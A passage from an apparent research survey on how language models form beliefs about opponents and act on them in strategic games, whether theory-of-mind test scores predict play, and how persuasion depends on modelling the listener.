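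In the first rounds, Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. The correlation between the actual and the correct changes fell below half of its initial value by round 10 in the two-action games, and by the third turn in the other two. Some of this may be measurement error, because after many rounds a well-informed belief is close to 0 or 1, where a tiny error in the decoded probability greatly changes the odds. But the verbal beliefs of newer models also drifted, more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered.

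### The belief-action gap

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned by best-responding to their own decoded beliefs. This would have raised the payoff in about 95% of 1,000 two-action games. That figure counts even small gains, because it compares the best response with the probabilities that the model gave to each action. A model that was 99% likely to choose the right action would still count as improvable.

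On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. Best-responding to its decoded beliefs would have raised its score to about 97.5, closing 96.2% of the distance to perfect play. In the accounting from the start of this report, Llama lost about 2.5 points to errors in its forecast and about 63 to errors in its response, and this second loss is the belief-action gap. Sobotka and colleagues also found a gap when they used the models' verbal beliefs instead of the decoded ones, or counted only each model's most likely action.

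The gap means the model contained information that would have supported much better play. The model may never have formed a forecast from that information, rather than forming one and then miscalculating. In these games the decoded belief is little more than a count of past moves, and the count may never reach the part of the network that chooses the action. Sobotka and colleagues accept this possibility and treat it as one way a model can fail to turn beliefs into actions.

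Steering the models tests whether the decoded beliefs affect their choices. A probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal numbers. Adding a multiple of that direction to h changes the belief that the probe decodes, for example to the belief that an opponent holds a higher card. If the model uses the same direction when it chooses, it should start to play as if the card were higher. In the two-action games, steering moved the models' choices toward the target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it did no better than chance. The decoded beliefs therefore have some influence on play, but not much, unless the models store most of what they use in a form that the probe misses.

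Part of the gap comes from how the actions are labeled, not from strategy. When the best action was called A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, they gave it much less. They still favored the same letter when the researchers switched the order in which the actions appeared. GPT-5.4 mini preferred B instead. Relabeling changed the models' moves through this habit, not through their skill at calculation, and it hardly affected the accuracy of their beliefs.

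Putting the decoded belief into the prompt gives better evidence of poor calculation. A model told that the opponent plays A 60% of the time only has to work out two weighted averages and pick the larger. The open models changed their moves a lot when given this information, but they didn't consistently earn more. They seem to be bad at working out the best move from a belief, at least when they have to answer at once.

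Newer models do better at acting on their beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff by best-responding to its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games, so the gap between belief and action returned when the calculation became slightly harder.

A model can also choose well when its beliefs are poor. Sobotka and colleagues measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type. The probes had the most trouble identifying the type when the prompt described the types only by their payoffs, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in that condition and Qwen3 86%. Both models did worse when the prompt explicitly described how each type played. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the history and the payoffs without working out the type.

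The test's design may also have raised the score. In the example printed in the paper, one type plays A about 51% of the time in equilibrium, and the other plays A 70% of the time. Against either type, the model's two actions earn the same, for the same reason that bluffing and checking were equally good in Kuhn's poker. If such ties count as correct, they raise the score whichever action the model chooses.

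### Opponents with known beliefs

For their hide-and-seek game, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded decisions, each labeled with the best reply to the opponent's actual next move. Against the order-2 opponent, the model's average result over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, also trained to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own, improved in both roles too.

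The second version's forecasts were still poor. On six recorded matches, the average squared error of its move forecasts fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131, but always saying 50% would have given an error of 0.052. When it reported what the opponent believed about its own next move, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.011 for always saying 50%.

Always saying 50% is a hard standard to beat. Its error of 0.011 means that the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 0.1 away from 50%, so a report that leaned the right way but too far could easily do worse. But a player's choice depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. If the opponent will go left with probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.99 leads to the right choice despite a squared error of 0.15, while a forecast of 0.5 has an error of only 0.01 but doesn't help the player choose. Play in this game can therefore improve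 a great deal while forecasts stay inaccurate.

Training the model directly on forecasts worked better, but mainly when the prompt described the opponent. The trained model's error was 0.012 with the opponent's type and settings in the prompt and 0.052 without them. A further round of training that left these details out of half the examples cut the error on unidentified opponents by 32%, compared with the same training with the details always included. But forecasts of the simplest opponent got worse.

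Other results show that choosing a response can fail or succeed separately from forecasting. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B often named a best action that didn't fit the forecast it had just written. As seeker it should have named the action it forecast, but it did so in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. As hider it should have named the opposite action, and it did so in 959. Since there are only two actions, it named the opposite one most of the time in both roles, so its high score as hider may come from a habit that suited the role. In a different experiment, reinforcement learning (training by reward) made the model's forecasts, stated best responses and moves consistent with one another more than 99% of the time. Its forecasts were still worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and it lost an average of 4.4 points a match.

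Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a forecast and a move in three ways, and under each one it chose the best response to its own forecast in all 54 decisions. But the forecasts were often wrong. In another test, with 54 decisions from six recorded matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it worked from its own estimate of what the opponent believed, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers gave it the opponent's true belief. It did much worse with beliefs from other matches, so the improvement came from the content of the belief and not merely from having a number in the prompt.

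Six matches are a small sample, and opponents in recorded matches can't react to what the model does. The true belief also makes the choice easy. If a seeker expects the model to go left, the seeker will probably go left, so the model should go right.

In a more revealing test, GPT-5.4 received the exact rules by which its opponents update their beliefs, and it calculated their move probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. It can therefore do the nested reasoning once it knows the rules. Its forecasts in ordinary play are poor because it has trouble inferring from the history what kind of opponent it is facing. A short history may fit several kinds, but GPT-5.4 didn't use all the information available. In a larger set of 24 matches, a predictor that the researchers had trained on similar opponents had an error of 0.019 from the same observations, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4.

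### From belief to move within a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can follow its beliefs and choices as they develop. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* describes 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, played by a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in 2025. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, then asked it which of five types the opponent was and whether it would cooperate or defect. They read its answers from the probabilities it gave to each option.

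Two of the five opponents reacted to the model. Tit-for-tat copied the model's previous move, and "grim" cooperated until the model defected once, then defected forever. The table shows how the model's answers changed between the start and the end of its reasoning, and how far through the reasoning its belief typically settled:

| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of best move | Belief settled |
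|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 | 40% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 | 29% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 | 67% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 | 88% |

The choice of move typically settled only 98% of the way through the text, after the belief about the opponent had settled. For every opponent, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than changes in the choice predicted later changes in belief. This fits a process in which the model first identifies its opponent and then chooses a move. The order is weak evidence that the belief causes the choice, though, because the decision usually comes at the end of a text that argues toward it.

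The model tended to defect when unsure. This usually worked well against grim, as it did against the random opponent, but it worked poorly against tit-for-tat, where the best response is to cooperate.

Reasoning made the model's play against tit-for-tat worse. In 94.6% of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent type, it had identified the right one earlier and then changed its answer. Its own moves also made the opponent harder to identify. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds in which both players defect, tit-for-tat is indistinguishable from an opponent that always defects. A poor move can therefore cause a poor forecast later, and scoring each step separately won't reveal this.

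### Why the studies disagree

Sobotka and colleagues found that models formed good beliefs about their opponents but responded poorly to them, while Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 responded perfectly to its forecasts, which were often wrong. The results differ probably because each study made a different step difficult. In Sobotka and colleagues' two-action games, opponents chose their moves with fixed probabilities, so counting past moves gave a good forecast, but choosing a response required arithmetic with four decimal payoffs. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the opponents kept learning about the model, which made them harder to forecast, but the best response only required matching the forecast or avoiding it.

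Results within the first study support the view that neither forming a belief nor acting on it is always the weak step. Beliefs became less accurate when identifying the opponent required more reasoning steps, and GPT-5.4 mini responded less well when it had three actions to compare.

The chance to reason before answering probably also matters. The open models in the first study had to reply with a single letter, while GPT-5.4 could reason first in the hide-and-seek tests. Among the newer models Sobotka and colleagues tried, those that reasoned in writing mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its beliefs about the opponent as it reasoned. But Qwen2.5-7B's answers as seeker show that writing down a forecast isn't enough, and reasoning misled the DeepSeek model about tit-for-tat. GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger model than the three open ones, so the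 comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

One study used probes and the other used reports, but this difference explains less. Sobotka and colleagues also found the belief-action gap with verbal beliefs, so probes didn't create it. Probes might still change what we conclude about GPT-5.4, but outside researchers don't have access to its internal activity. The model could contain a better estimate of the opponent's belief than the one it reports, and fail to use it. Supplying the true belief in the prompt would improve its choices equally whether it failed to use such an estimate or never had one. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief given to it in writing, but not whether it failed to infer the belief or failed to retrieve it.

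The rock-paper-scissors experiment outlined earlier, which makes forecasting and responding harder one at a time, could settle much of this if a single model played both fixed and learning opponents, with and without written reasoning. If harder payoffs made its forecasts worse only when it answered without written reasoning, forecasting and responding would probably be competing for the limited computation a model can do before it answers.

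## Whether theory-of-mind scores predict play

A company choosing a language model to negotiate for it could test each candidate on a hundred short stories about false beliefs or on a few hundred practice deals. The stories are much cheaper, but they are a reasonable substitute only if the models that do well on them also tend to get good deals. Psychologists say a test has predictive validity if its scores predict how the same people will do at something else, as school grades predict grades at university.

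A test can predict performance without measuring the ability it is named after. Even if Riemer and colleagues are right that models often fail to act on their own predictions, the models with the highest theory-of-mind scores might still play best, because a well-trained model is better at most things. A company could then use the scores to choose a model, but not to explain why that model plays well.

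### What a convincing comparison needs

Theory-of-mind scores must come from a test separate from the play they are meant to predict. If a teacher grades pupils' essays, and then grades their "understanding of essay writing" from the same essays, the two grades will agree closely. That agreement doesn't show that a separate test of understanding would have predicted who writes well.

A study also needs to test enough models. If the correlation between test scores and play is 0.5 among 14 models, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.81. Among 100 models, it would run from 0.34 to 0.63. A few faulty scores can produce a strong correlation in a small group, as they did in the audit by Pechon-Elkins and Chun.

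To predict play, scores must also differ between models, and on the classic tests they now hardly do. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude with and without written reasoning. All of them got full marks on the Sally story, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. All the models also got full marks on stories about lies, white lies, jokes, pretending and misunderstandings.

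De Haan and colleagues then wrote 14 new questions about altered stories. The models did well on ten of them and failed almost completely on the other four. In one of those four, Lin moves Adu's flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is apparently in plain sight, but the models still predict that Adu will look for it on the chest. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't distinguish good players from bad ones.

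Finally, the correlation must survive controlling for general capability, because almost any two tests will correlate across a mixed group of large and small models. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares eight models on video games, including the single-player puzzles Sokoban and 2048, and on 20 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, physics and coding. It reports positive correlations between several of the games and some of the benchmarks. If a mathematics test predicts a model's negotiating as well as a theory-of-mind test does, the company gains nothing from the theory-of-mind test.

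General capability may matter less in social games. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude from their review of benchmarks that neither larger models nor the usual ways of adding reasoning reliably improve social strategic behavior. But the effect of general capability can differ from game to game, so researchers have to measure it and account for it.

### The correlation in Hanabi

The best evidence that theory of mind correlates with good play comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. They can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain color or number. Tokens are scarce, so players usually have to convey more with a hint than its literal meaning. For example, a player told only that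 one of their cards is red may need to work out that their partner wants them to play it.

In *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), 14 models each played 30 to 50 five-player games of Hanabi. When a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected its partner to interpret the hint. The partner wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model graded how well these statements matched. The first-order score is the match between the reason and the partner's interpretation, so it measures how well the partner worked out what the hint meant. The second-order score is the match between the expected and actual interpretations.

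Across the 14 models, the average game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand one's own. But the 95% intervals are 0.38 to 0.92 and 0.07 to 0.85, so the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

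These are the results for some of the models, all on a 100-point scale:

| Model | Game score | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 61.98 | 20.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.20 | 81.74 | 69.79 |
| Qwen3-30b | 19.60 | 72.60 | 54.47 |
| Qwen3-8b | 22.88 | 82.29 | 60.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.56 | 83.81 | 72.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.00 | 87.05 | 68.31 |

A perfect game of Hanabi scores 25 points before rescaling, and on that scale even DeepSeek-R1 averaged only about 7.5. The correlation therefore describes differences among weak players and might not hold among strong ones.

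Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest exception. It had the second-highest second-order score of all 14 models, and its two theory-of-mind scores averaged 75.76, compared with 63.54 for Qwen3-30b. Yet Qwen3-30b's game score was almost three times as high. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8b were nearly equal at interpreting hints, but Qwen3-8b's game score was more than three times as high. A company choosing between these models by theory-of-mind scores would have picked the worse player in both comparisons.

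A bigger problem is that the theory-of-mind scores come from the same games as the play scores. Suppose a model gives a clear, helpful hint, such as pointing out a 1 when the partner can play any 1. The partner interprets it correctly, so the model that grades the statements gives high marks, and the hint also earns a point in the game. A confusing hint lowers both scores. Good hints could therefore produce the correlation even if the models were all equally good at inferring what their partners think. The grading model also has biases, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and it may give higher marks to well-written explanations.

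Liang and colleagues also don't control for general capability. The usual correction is a partial correlation. Let r(T,P) be the correlation between the test and play, and r(T,G) and r(P,G) the correlations of each with general capability. The correlation that remains among equally capable models is then

[r(T,P) − r(T,G) × r(P,G)] / √[(1 − r(T,G)²)(1 − r(P,G)²)]

If theory-of-mind scores and Hanabi performance each had a correlation of 0.6 with general capability, controlling for capability would lower the 0.76 correlation between them to about 0.6. If each had a correlation of 0.85 with capability, it would fall to about 0.14. Both assumptions are plausible for a group of models that ranges from a small 2024 Llama model to DeepSeek-R1.

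Game score and first-order score are correlated even among the nine models that weren't trained to reason at length. The published averages for these models give a correlation of 0.75. The other five models, which their developers trained to reason at length, mostly did well on both measures, but the gap between the two groups isn't the main cause of the correlation across all 14. The nine models still differ a great deal in size and age, however.

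### Tests taken outside the game

Few researchers have given models a separate theory-of-mind test and compared the scores with how the models play. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) did this with eight open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*. They collected existing tests of about a dozen abilities, including theory of mind, planning and working memory. They compared the models' scores on these tests with their results on two large question-and-answer benchmarks and in dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it.

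Theory-of-mind scores correlated more strongly with the games than with the benchmarks. A test of general capability alone should have correlated about equally well with both, so the difference partly answers the objection about Hanabi. However, Momentè and colleagues list working memory and emotional intelligence, not theory of mind, as the abilities that correlated significantly with the games but not with the benchmarks.

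Eight models is also a very small sample. They form 28 pairs, and two rankings without ties must agree on at least 23 of those pairs for their correlation to be significant at the 5% level. Momentè and colleagues call their analysis speculative. Their games are mostly about describing and guessing, and three of the seven are versions of Wordle, a word puzzle that takes little insight into anyone else. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. The result justifies a larger study, but it doesn't much help a company predict how a model will negotiate.

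*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to compare what models know about their partners with what they do. Several agents share a simulated home, but each can enter only some of the rooms, has its own private information and can send a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may have to put a bowl on a table and make sure that another agent, which can't see the table, knows it is there. After each attempt, the agents answer questions about what the others know. Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if agents could complete it when everyone had all the private information, so a failure shouldn't just mean that the model can't carry out the physical steps.

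These are the success rates of four models on the standard tasks:

| Model | Completed the task | Answered the belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% |

OpenAI's o3 was the best of the four at answering questions about its partners and the worst at working with them. Kimi-K2.5 doesn't fit this pattern. It did poorly at both, with 6.1% on each measure in the cooperative tasks, although some of its runs were missing.

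On a harder set of tasks, none of the seven models that Juneja and colleagues tested completed any task in all three attempts, while they answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. Comparing these figures overstates the gap, because only the completion figure requires three successes out of three. A fairer comparison applies that standard to both, and Gemini-Pro met it for the belief questions in 37.5% of tasks. Low completion rates were also to be expected, because the process that produced the hard tasks started mostly from tasks that models had already failed.

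More strangely, the belief questions were easier on the hard tasks. Gemini-Pro's score on the questions rose from 27.5% to 63.3%, while its task completion rate fell from 39.2% to 6.7%. Perhaps agents who fail a task have told each other less, so there is less to keep track of. If so, a high score can result from bad teamwork, and these scores have the same weakness as those in Hanabi.

### Live games without test scores

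Two larger projects from 2026 might have settled the matter, but neither set test scores beside play. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested 14 models in a game where two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. Each copy has a profession. In one round, a tailor and a surgeon both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". What they should choose depends on what they know:

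| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It fits both of them |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric |
| Neither knows the other's | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations, while most other models made it in only 20–30% of rounds in the second. When neither player knew the other's profession, models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even with that prompt, most succeeded in only 10–30% of rounds. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

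Rocca and colleagues contrast these failures with models' high scores on traditional tests, but they took those scores from earlier studies and didn't give the tests to their own 14 models. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models with the best test scores also coordinated best, though it does show that a model can pass the tests, as many now do, and still coordinate badly. Rocca and colleagues also found many rounds in which the models' written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the players still chose different words.

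Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because Rocca and colleagues had used it to write the scenarios, and Gemini and Llama may associate different words with a surgeon. The expected answers are also debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon, so "stitches" would be a sensible choice even when the prompt doesn't reveal the other player's profession. The scoring counts a match on that word as accidental, although the players have won the game.

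*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes the other project, a live competition with 944 AI agents from 76 teams. (A separate persuasion task has the same name.) The agents played four games: Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields; Codenames, a team game of one-word clues; Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf; and a three-player prisoner's dilemma with messages. The organizers rated the agents by their results against one another and published almost 30,000 games, so anyone could now give the underlying models a theory-of-mind test and compare the scores with the agents' results.

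Such a comparison would first have to account for rule-breaking. In the final stage, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games and 38.6% of Codenames games contained at least one error, such as a clue that revealed a hidden word. An agent can rise in the ratings because its opponents make illegal moves, and the organizers warn that this distorted the Secret Mafia rankings especially. No test of social insight could predict that part of a rating very well. The prisoner's dilemma had no errors and Colonel Blotto had them in 8.5% of games, so these two would give a fairer comparison.

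In the competition's open division for the three games other than Secret Mafia, the winning agent was built on Qwen3-8B, a small model that its team had trained by reinforcement learning on the games. It finished ahead of GPT-5, which had prompts but no such training. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on the traditional tests that de Haan and colleagues used. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to beat it on those tests, and training on Colonel Blotto probably wouldn't change that much. Test scores may still predict play among models without special training, but practice at a particular game can easily outweigh them. The same thing happened on a small scale in the hide-and-seek experiments, where training improved a model's play while its reports of the opponent's beliefs stayed poor.

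A program can play a social game well without any theory of mind. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, designed a word game to test theory of mind and to be as easy as possible in every other way. The language models they tested played worse than people and worse than simple programs based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture how words are related. These programs do not represent what another player believes. Theory of mind may still help in this game, but the best test for predicting who wins would also have to measure word association.

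The same goes for other habits that help in a particular game. In the contest between employee and employer that Sohail and colleagues ran, a group's average earnings correlated at 0.735 with how often its players changed their choice from one round to the next, which a player can do without thinking about the employer. This correlation is about as high as the best one in Hanabi, although with eight groups the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95.

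### Raising the score and watching what else improves

Researchers can raise one model's theory-of-mind score and see whether it gets better at anything else. Differences in general capability confound this test much less than they confound comparisons between models, because the model is largely the same before and after.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve theory of mind in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with four techniques that other researchers had developed for theory-of-mind tests. One prompt has the model anticipate what might happen next and reflect on it, and another has it consider what the other person knows. The other two techniques train the model further, one on worked examples and one by reward. The researchers adapted all four to conversation, for instance by rewriting the training stories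 in the first person, but they couldn't apply reward training to GPT-4o. The techniques raised both models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

Gong and colleagues then measured how well the models helped simulated users. Some tasks had a definite goal, such as solving a mathematics or physics problem, writing code or editing a document. Others were about the user's experience, such as counseling and emotional support. These are the results for GPT-4o, with an asterisk for a statistically significant gain over the unchanged model:

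| Version of GPT-4o | Problem solving (% correct) | Counseling (rating) | Emotional support (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.18 | 7.37 | 7.36 |
| Prompt to anticipate and reflect | 83.43 | 7.58* | 7.54* |
| Prompt to take the user's perspective | 82.63 | 7.58* | 7.42* |
| Training on examples | 83.31 | 7.40 | 7.47* |

No technique significantly improved either model on any task with a definite goal, including coding and editing. Llama's overall problem-solving score fell slightly with all four techniques, and training on examples significantly lowered its physics score, by 6.55 points. In the conversations about feelings, GPT-4o mostly improved, but Llama's results were mixed. The perspective prompt helped Llama, while both kinds of training significantly lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

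People showed little preference among the versions. Gong and colleagues recruited 100 participants, who each chose a personally meaningful situation, such as a job crisis or pressure at university. They discussed it for three rounds and ranked anonymous replies from different versions of one model. Among the GPT-4o versions, participants ranked the reflection-prompt version first 29.1% of the time and the unchanged version 21.9% of the time. The overall differences in rank were not significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). The gains of about 0.2 points in the simulated conversations may be too small for people to notice.

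This is good evidence that raising a model's test score doesn't necessarily make it more useful, but weaker evidence that test scores fail to predict performance. Coaching can raise pupils' exam marks without making them better students, and the exam may still predict which uncoached pupils will do well. The techniques may similarly have coached the models to handle theory-of-mind questions. Both models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are also old, dating from 2024.

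The tasks are also a poor stand-in for strategic play. A user who wants help with a physics problem has the same goal as the model, so there is no opponent to anticipate and neither side has a reason to hide anything. Solving the problem depends mostly on physics. A technique that doesn't improve physics answers might still help a model estimate how badly a seller needs the money.

An experiment in hidden-role games suggests that better information about other players can matter a lot. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports 200 pairs of games with the same model and matching random starts. In one game of each pair, the players' prompts included explicit estimates of hidden information. In the other, the prompts had the same structure but no estimates. The good side won 39.0% of games with the estimates and 20.5% without them. It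 won only with the estimates in 58 pairs and only without them in 21.

Giving the model these beliefs about the other players nearly doubled the good side's wins, so such beliefs can affect who wins, at least in this kind of game. That rules out one reason why theory-of-mind scores might not predict play. The result can't show that the scores do predict play, because the model didn't have to form the beliefs itself or answer any test questions.

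Agents with a higher level of theory of mind don't always cooperate better. *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) compared agents that worked together on programming tasks with theory of mind set to a lower or a higher level, and those at the lower level tended to cooperate more. An agent that reasons more deeply about its colleagues may see more reasons to act on its own, so even a perfect test of that reasoning would not necessarily give the best colleague the highest score.

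### People who take the tests and play the games

People are a useful comparison because psychologists designed these tests for them, and because researchers can recruit hundreds of people but might find only a dozen models. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) gave people a set of tests and had them play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The opponents became harder to predict over three experiments: first programs with stable patterns, then programs that changed their patterns at random, and finally other people.

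The tests covered more than false beliefs. In one, participants read stories about complicated social situations and answered questions of up to five levels, such as what one person believes another thinks a third believes. In another, they had to identify emotions from pictures of eyes. Others measured empathy, thinking style and the ability to imagine a scene from another position.

Only one of the individual tests, the one with nested beliefs, predicted how well people played, and the association was moderate. This makes sense for rock-paper-scissors, where a good player has to think about what the opponent expects. The result also suggests that "theory of mind" is too broad a label for a useful test. A company that wants a negotiator should probably test for the kind of reasoning that negotiation requires rather than add up scores for empathy, emotion recognition and false beliefs.

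The test of nested beliefs also demands memory and logic, so people may do well on it because they reason well in general. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the test still predicts play among people with equal analytic ability. Nguyen and colleagues instead looked for factors shared by several tests. They found one that combines nested beliefs, recognizing emotions and spatial reasoning, and people who scored high on it did better against changing programs and human opponents. Because this factor includes spatial reasoning, the result can't show that insight into other minds helps beyond general ability.

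A second factor combined interpersonal skills with a preference for rational thinking, and people who scored high on it played worse. The scores came from self-report questionnaires, in which people rated, for example, how well an empathetic statement described them. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone is good at predicting an opponent's moves.

Some evidence suggests that social skill matters beyond analytic ability when people work together. Gong and colleagues cite research by Woolley and colleagues, who found that a group's performance across different tasks depends more on its members' social sensitivity than on their individual IQ. That sensitivity is usually measured with a test that uses pictures of eyes, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the test measures how well people recognize emotions, not how well they reason about beliefs. The members of such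 a group also want the same result, so it is unclear whether the finding applies to haggling or poker, where the other person may be trying to hide what they feel.

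## Persuasion with and without a model of the listener

A car dealer who learns that a customer worries about running costs can talk about fuel economy and not mention the price of tires. Another dealer gives every customer the same long, well-rehearsed pitch. Both may sell cars, but only the first needs to know anything about the customer. Language models also persuade people, and they could be using either method. If they mostly rely on a standard pitch, they could persuade people well even if they are poor at judging what a listener thinks.

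### What a persuader gains by knowing the listener

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, it doesn't commit the sender to anything, and the listener can't verify it. The false announcement of scissors was cheap talk. So is telling a friend where to meet, but the friend can believe it because both people want to meet. When interests conflict, a rational listener has little reason to believe cheap talk.

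Some persuaders can't lie but can decide what evidence the listener will see. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion describes this situation. Before knowing the facts, the persuader publicly commits to a rule for turning them into signals. The listener knows the rule, sees the signal and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses this theory to define how persuasive a language model is.

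In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of these 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

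No other rule leads to more convictions. Because the judge knows the rule, the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt after the report must average 0.3, the estimate before it. If the judge convicts a fraction c of defendants, and only when the estimate is at least 0.5, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6.

The prosecutor gets this result only by committing to the rule. A prosecutor who could write the report freely would write "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing from it and acquit everyone.

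The prosecutor also has to know what probability of guilt the judge requires to convict. If the judge requires 0.6, the investigation just described produces no convictions, because its reports never raise the judge's belief above 0.5. A prosecutor who knew this would design the investigation to report "guilty" for only 20 of the 70 innocent defendants, and would win 50 convictions. Now suppose half of all judges require 0.5 and half require 0.6. A prosecutor who can't tell them apart does best to plan for the strict ones, and convicts 50% of defendants before either kind. A prosecutor who can ask each judge first convicts 60% before lenient judges and 50% before strict ones, or 55% on average.

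Knowing the listener is therefore worth five percentage points in this example. In general, let r(m, θ) be the chance that message m persuades a listener of type θ. The value of knowing the type is

E[max over m of r(m, θ)] − max over m of E[r(m, θ)]

A model of the listener helps a persuader only to the extent that listeners differ in what persuades them. Its benefit is the average success of a persuader who picks the best message for each listener, minus the success of the single message that works best on average. If one message is best for everybody, the difference is zero, however persuasive that message is.

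Unlike the judge, real listeners may also not ask what the speaker has left out, and a confident tone or a long list of facts may sway them. A speaker can use either tactic without knowing who is listening.

Cheng and You had language models argue for claims taken from debate websites and similar sources, with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the listener. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 changed the listener's stated position more. To test whether the small model was a reasonable stand-in, the study had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and they found its changes of position mostly sensible in direction and size. In the formal set-up, the listener sees the message but not the rule that produced it, so the sender isn't committed to a rule, and the exchange is closer to cheap talk than to the prosecutor's investigation. The results don't show whether the stronger models were more persuasive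 because they worked out what the listener believed.

### A listener that only the right facts can move

Testing this requires a listener on whom the standard pitch fails. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* introduced a task with such a listener in July 2025, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* extended it in February 2026. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals on a subject such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, and the listener likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of those things. The persuader wants one of the proposals to win and knows all nine effects, while the listener doesn't know four of them.

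This example follows the one in the paper. The listener likes safety, development speed and public trust, and doesn't know the facts marked "hidden":

| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Raises (hidden) | No effect |
| B | No effect | Raises (hidden) | Raises (hidden) |
| C | Lowers (hidden) | No effect | Raises |

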